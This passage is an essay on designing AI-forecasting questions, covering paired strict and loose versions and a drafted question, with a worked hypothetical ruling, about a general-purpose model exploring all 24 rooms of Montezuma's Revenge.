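Strict and loose versions are most useful when one contains the other. If every system that passes the strict test has reached the milestone $M$, and every system that has reached it would pass the loose test, then

$$P(\text{strict})\leq P(M)\leq P(\text{loose})$$

Forecasts of 20% for the harder version and 60% for the easier one would put the milestone's probability somewhere between them, and nobody would have to agree on an exact definition. The two Olympiad questions don't quite fit this pattern, because an AI could solve problem six and still miss gold. The versions also need to be far enough apart. Cotra wrote an easy and a hard forecast for each of five kinds of task, giving the easy ones about 80% and the hard ones about 20%, and later decided that the pair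 about AI-made films was too close together.

The biggest drawback of precision is that it can make a question lose its relevance. Tetlock's trade-off between rigour and relevance applies to any subject, but it is worse for AI. Cotra notes that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. This is because if a computer can mark the answers, a developer can use the same kind of marking to train a model, so writing a precise test helps models pass it sooner. Work that depends on judgment doesn't benefit in the same way. Precise milestones will therefore tend to resolve Yes before the broad ability they represent has arrived, and the gap may grow the longer a question stays open.

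It is better to write precise questions that expire after perhaps two or three years, and then replace them, than to use vaguer wording, which would only leave the problem to the adjudicator. A question about a panel's overall judgment can run alongside them for longer, so that forecasters can see when the answers to the two kinds of question start to differ.

### Rewriting the Atari test

Astra's run in September showed how much the 24-room, 100-hour criterion in Anthony's question leaves open. Metaculus shouldn't edit it now, but a new question could run beside it, with this text:

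> Will a general-purpose AI model explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* in an official test by 31 December 2028?
>
> 1. **Purpose.** The test measures whether a model can find its way through a difficult place with very little feedback.
> 2. **Game.** The tester uses the original Atari 2600 game and an emulator version published with this question. A room on the attached map counts once the explorer enters it, in any game or level during the attempt.
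> 3. **Harness.** The model sees only the screen and uses only the joystick and button. It may use memory features that its developer offers to all customers. It may not search the web or receive coordinates, data from the game's memory or advice about the game.
> 4. **Budget.** An attempt ends after 21.6 million frames or $20,000 of computing at public prices. Paused time does not count toward the frame limit.
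> 5. **Training.** The developer must state in writing that the model did not practise this game in training. The model may have read about it.
> 6. **Pass.** The model must enter all 24 rooms in at least two of three attempts.
> 7. **People.** A named laboratory has agreed to test the leading models every December. Three named judges rule by majority, and each has named a successor.
> 8. **Other cases.** Exploiting the emulator or harness voids an attempt. The judges settle anything else according to the purpose, but may not add requirements. If no model has passed and the laboratory does not run the final test, the judges annul the question.

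A strict version would keep every rule but replace the map. The laboratory would build a new 24-room pyramid each year from the game's own ladders, keys and skulls, and keep it secret until the test. A model that had read every walkthrough would still have to explore. Testing each model on both versions could cost up to $120,000, which is probably the main reason nobody writes questions like this.

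Suppose that in December 2027 a model enters all 24 rooms in two of its three attempts at the original game. Each successful attempt takes 55 hours of play but 400 hours of real time, because the game pauses whenever the model thinks. In one of them, a bug in the original game lets the explorer pass through a wall by jumping at a corner. Sceptics object to the pauses, the walkthroughs and the use of the bug.

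The pauses are irrelevant under rule 4, and rule 5 allows the walkthroughs. The wall is harder to judge because rule 8 covers bugs in the emulator and the harness, but not in the game itself. One side could argue that the model skipped part of the search that the test measures, and the other that it used only the joystick, as human players do when they find the same trick. The judges should probably count the attempt, because rejecting it would add a requirement, but forecasters could not have been sure that they would. So the draft needs one more sentence before anyone forecasts it: "Bugs that a player can trigger with the joystick and button count as ordinary play."

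With that sentence, the original version resolves Yes. If the same model reaches only 17 rooms of the secret pyramid, the strict version stays open. A sceptic can say that the model has not shown it can explore an unfamiliar place, and can point to a question that set this test a year earlier.
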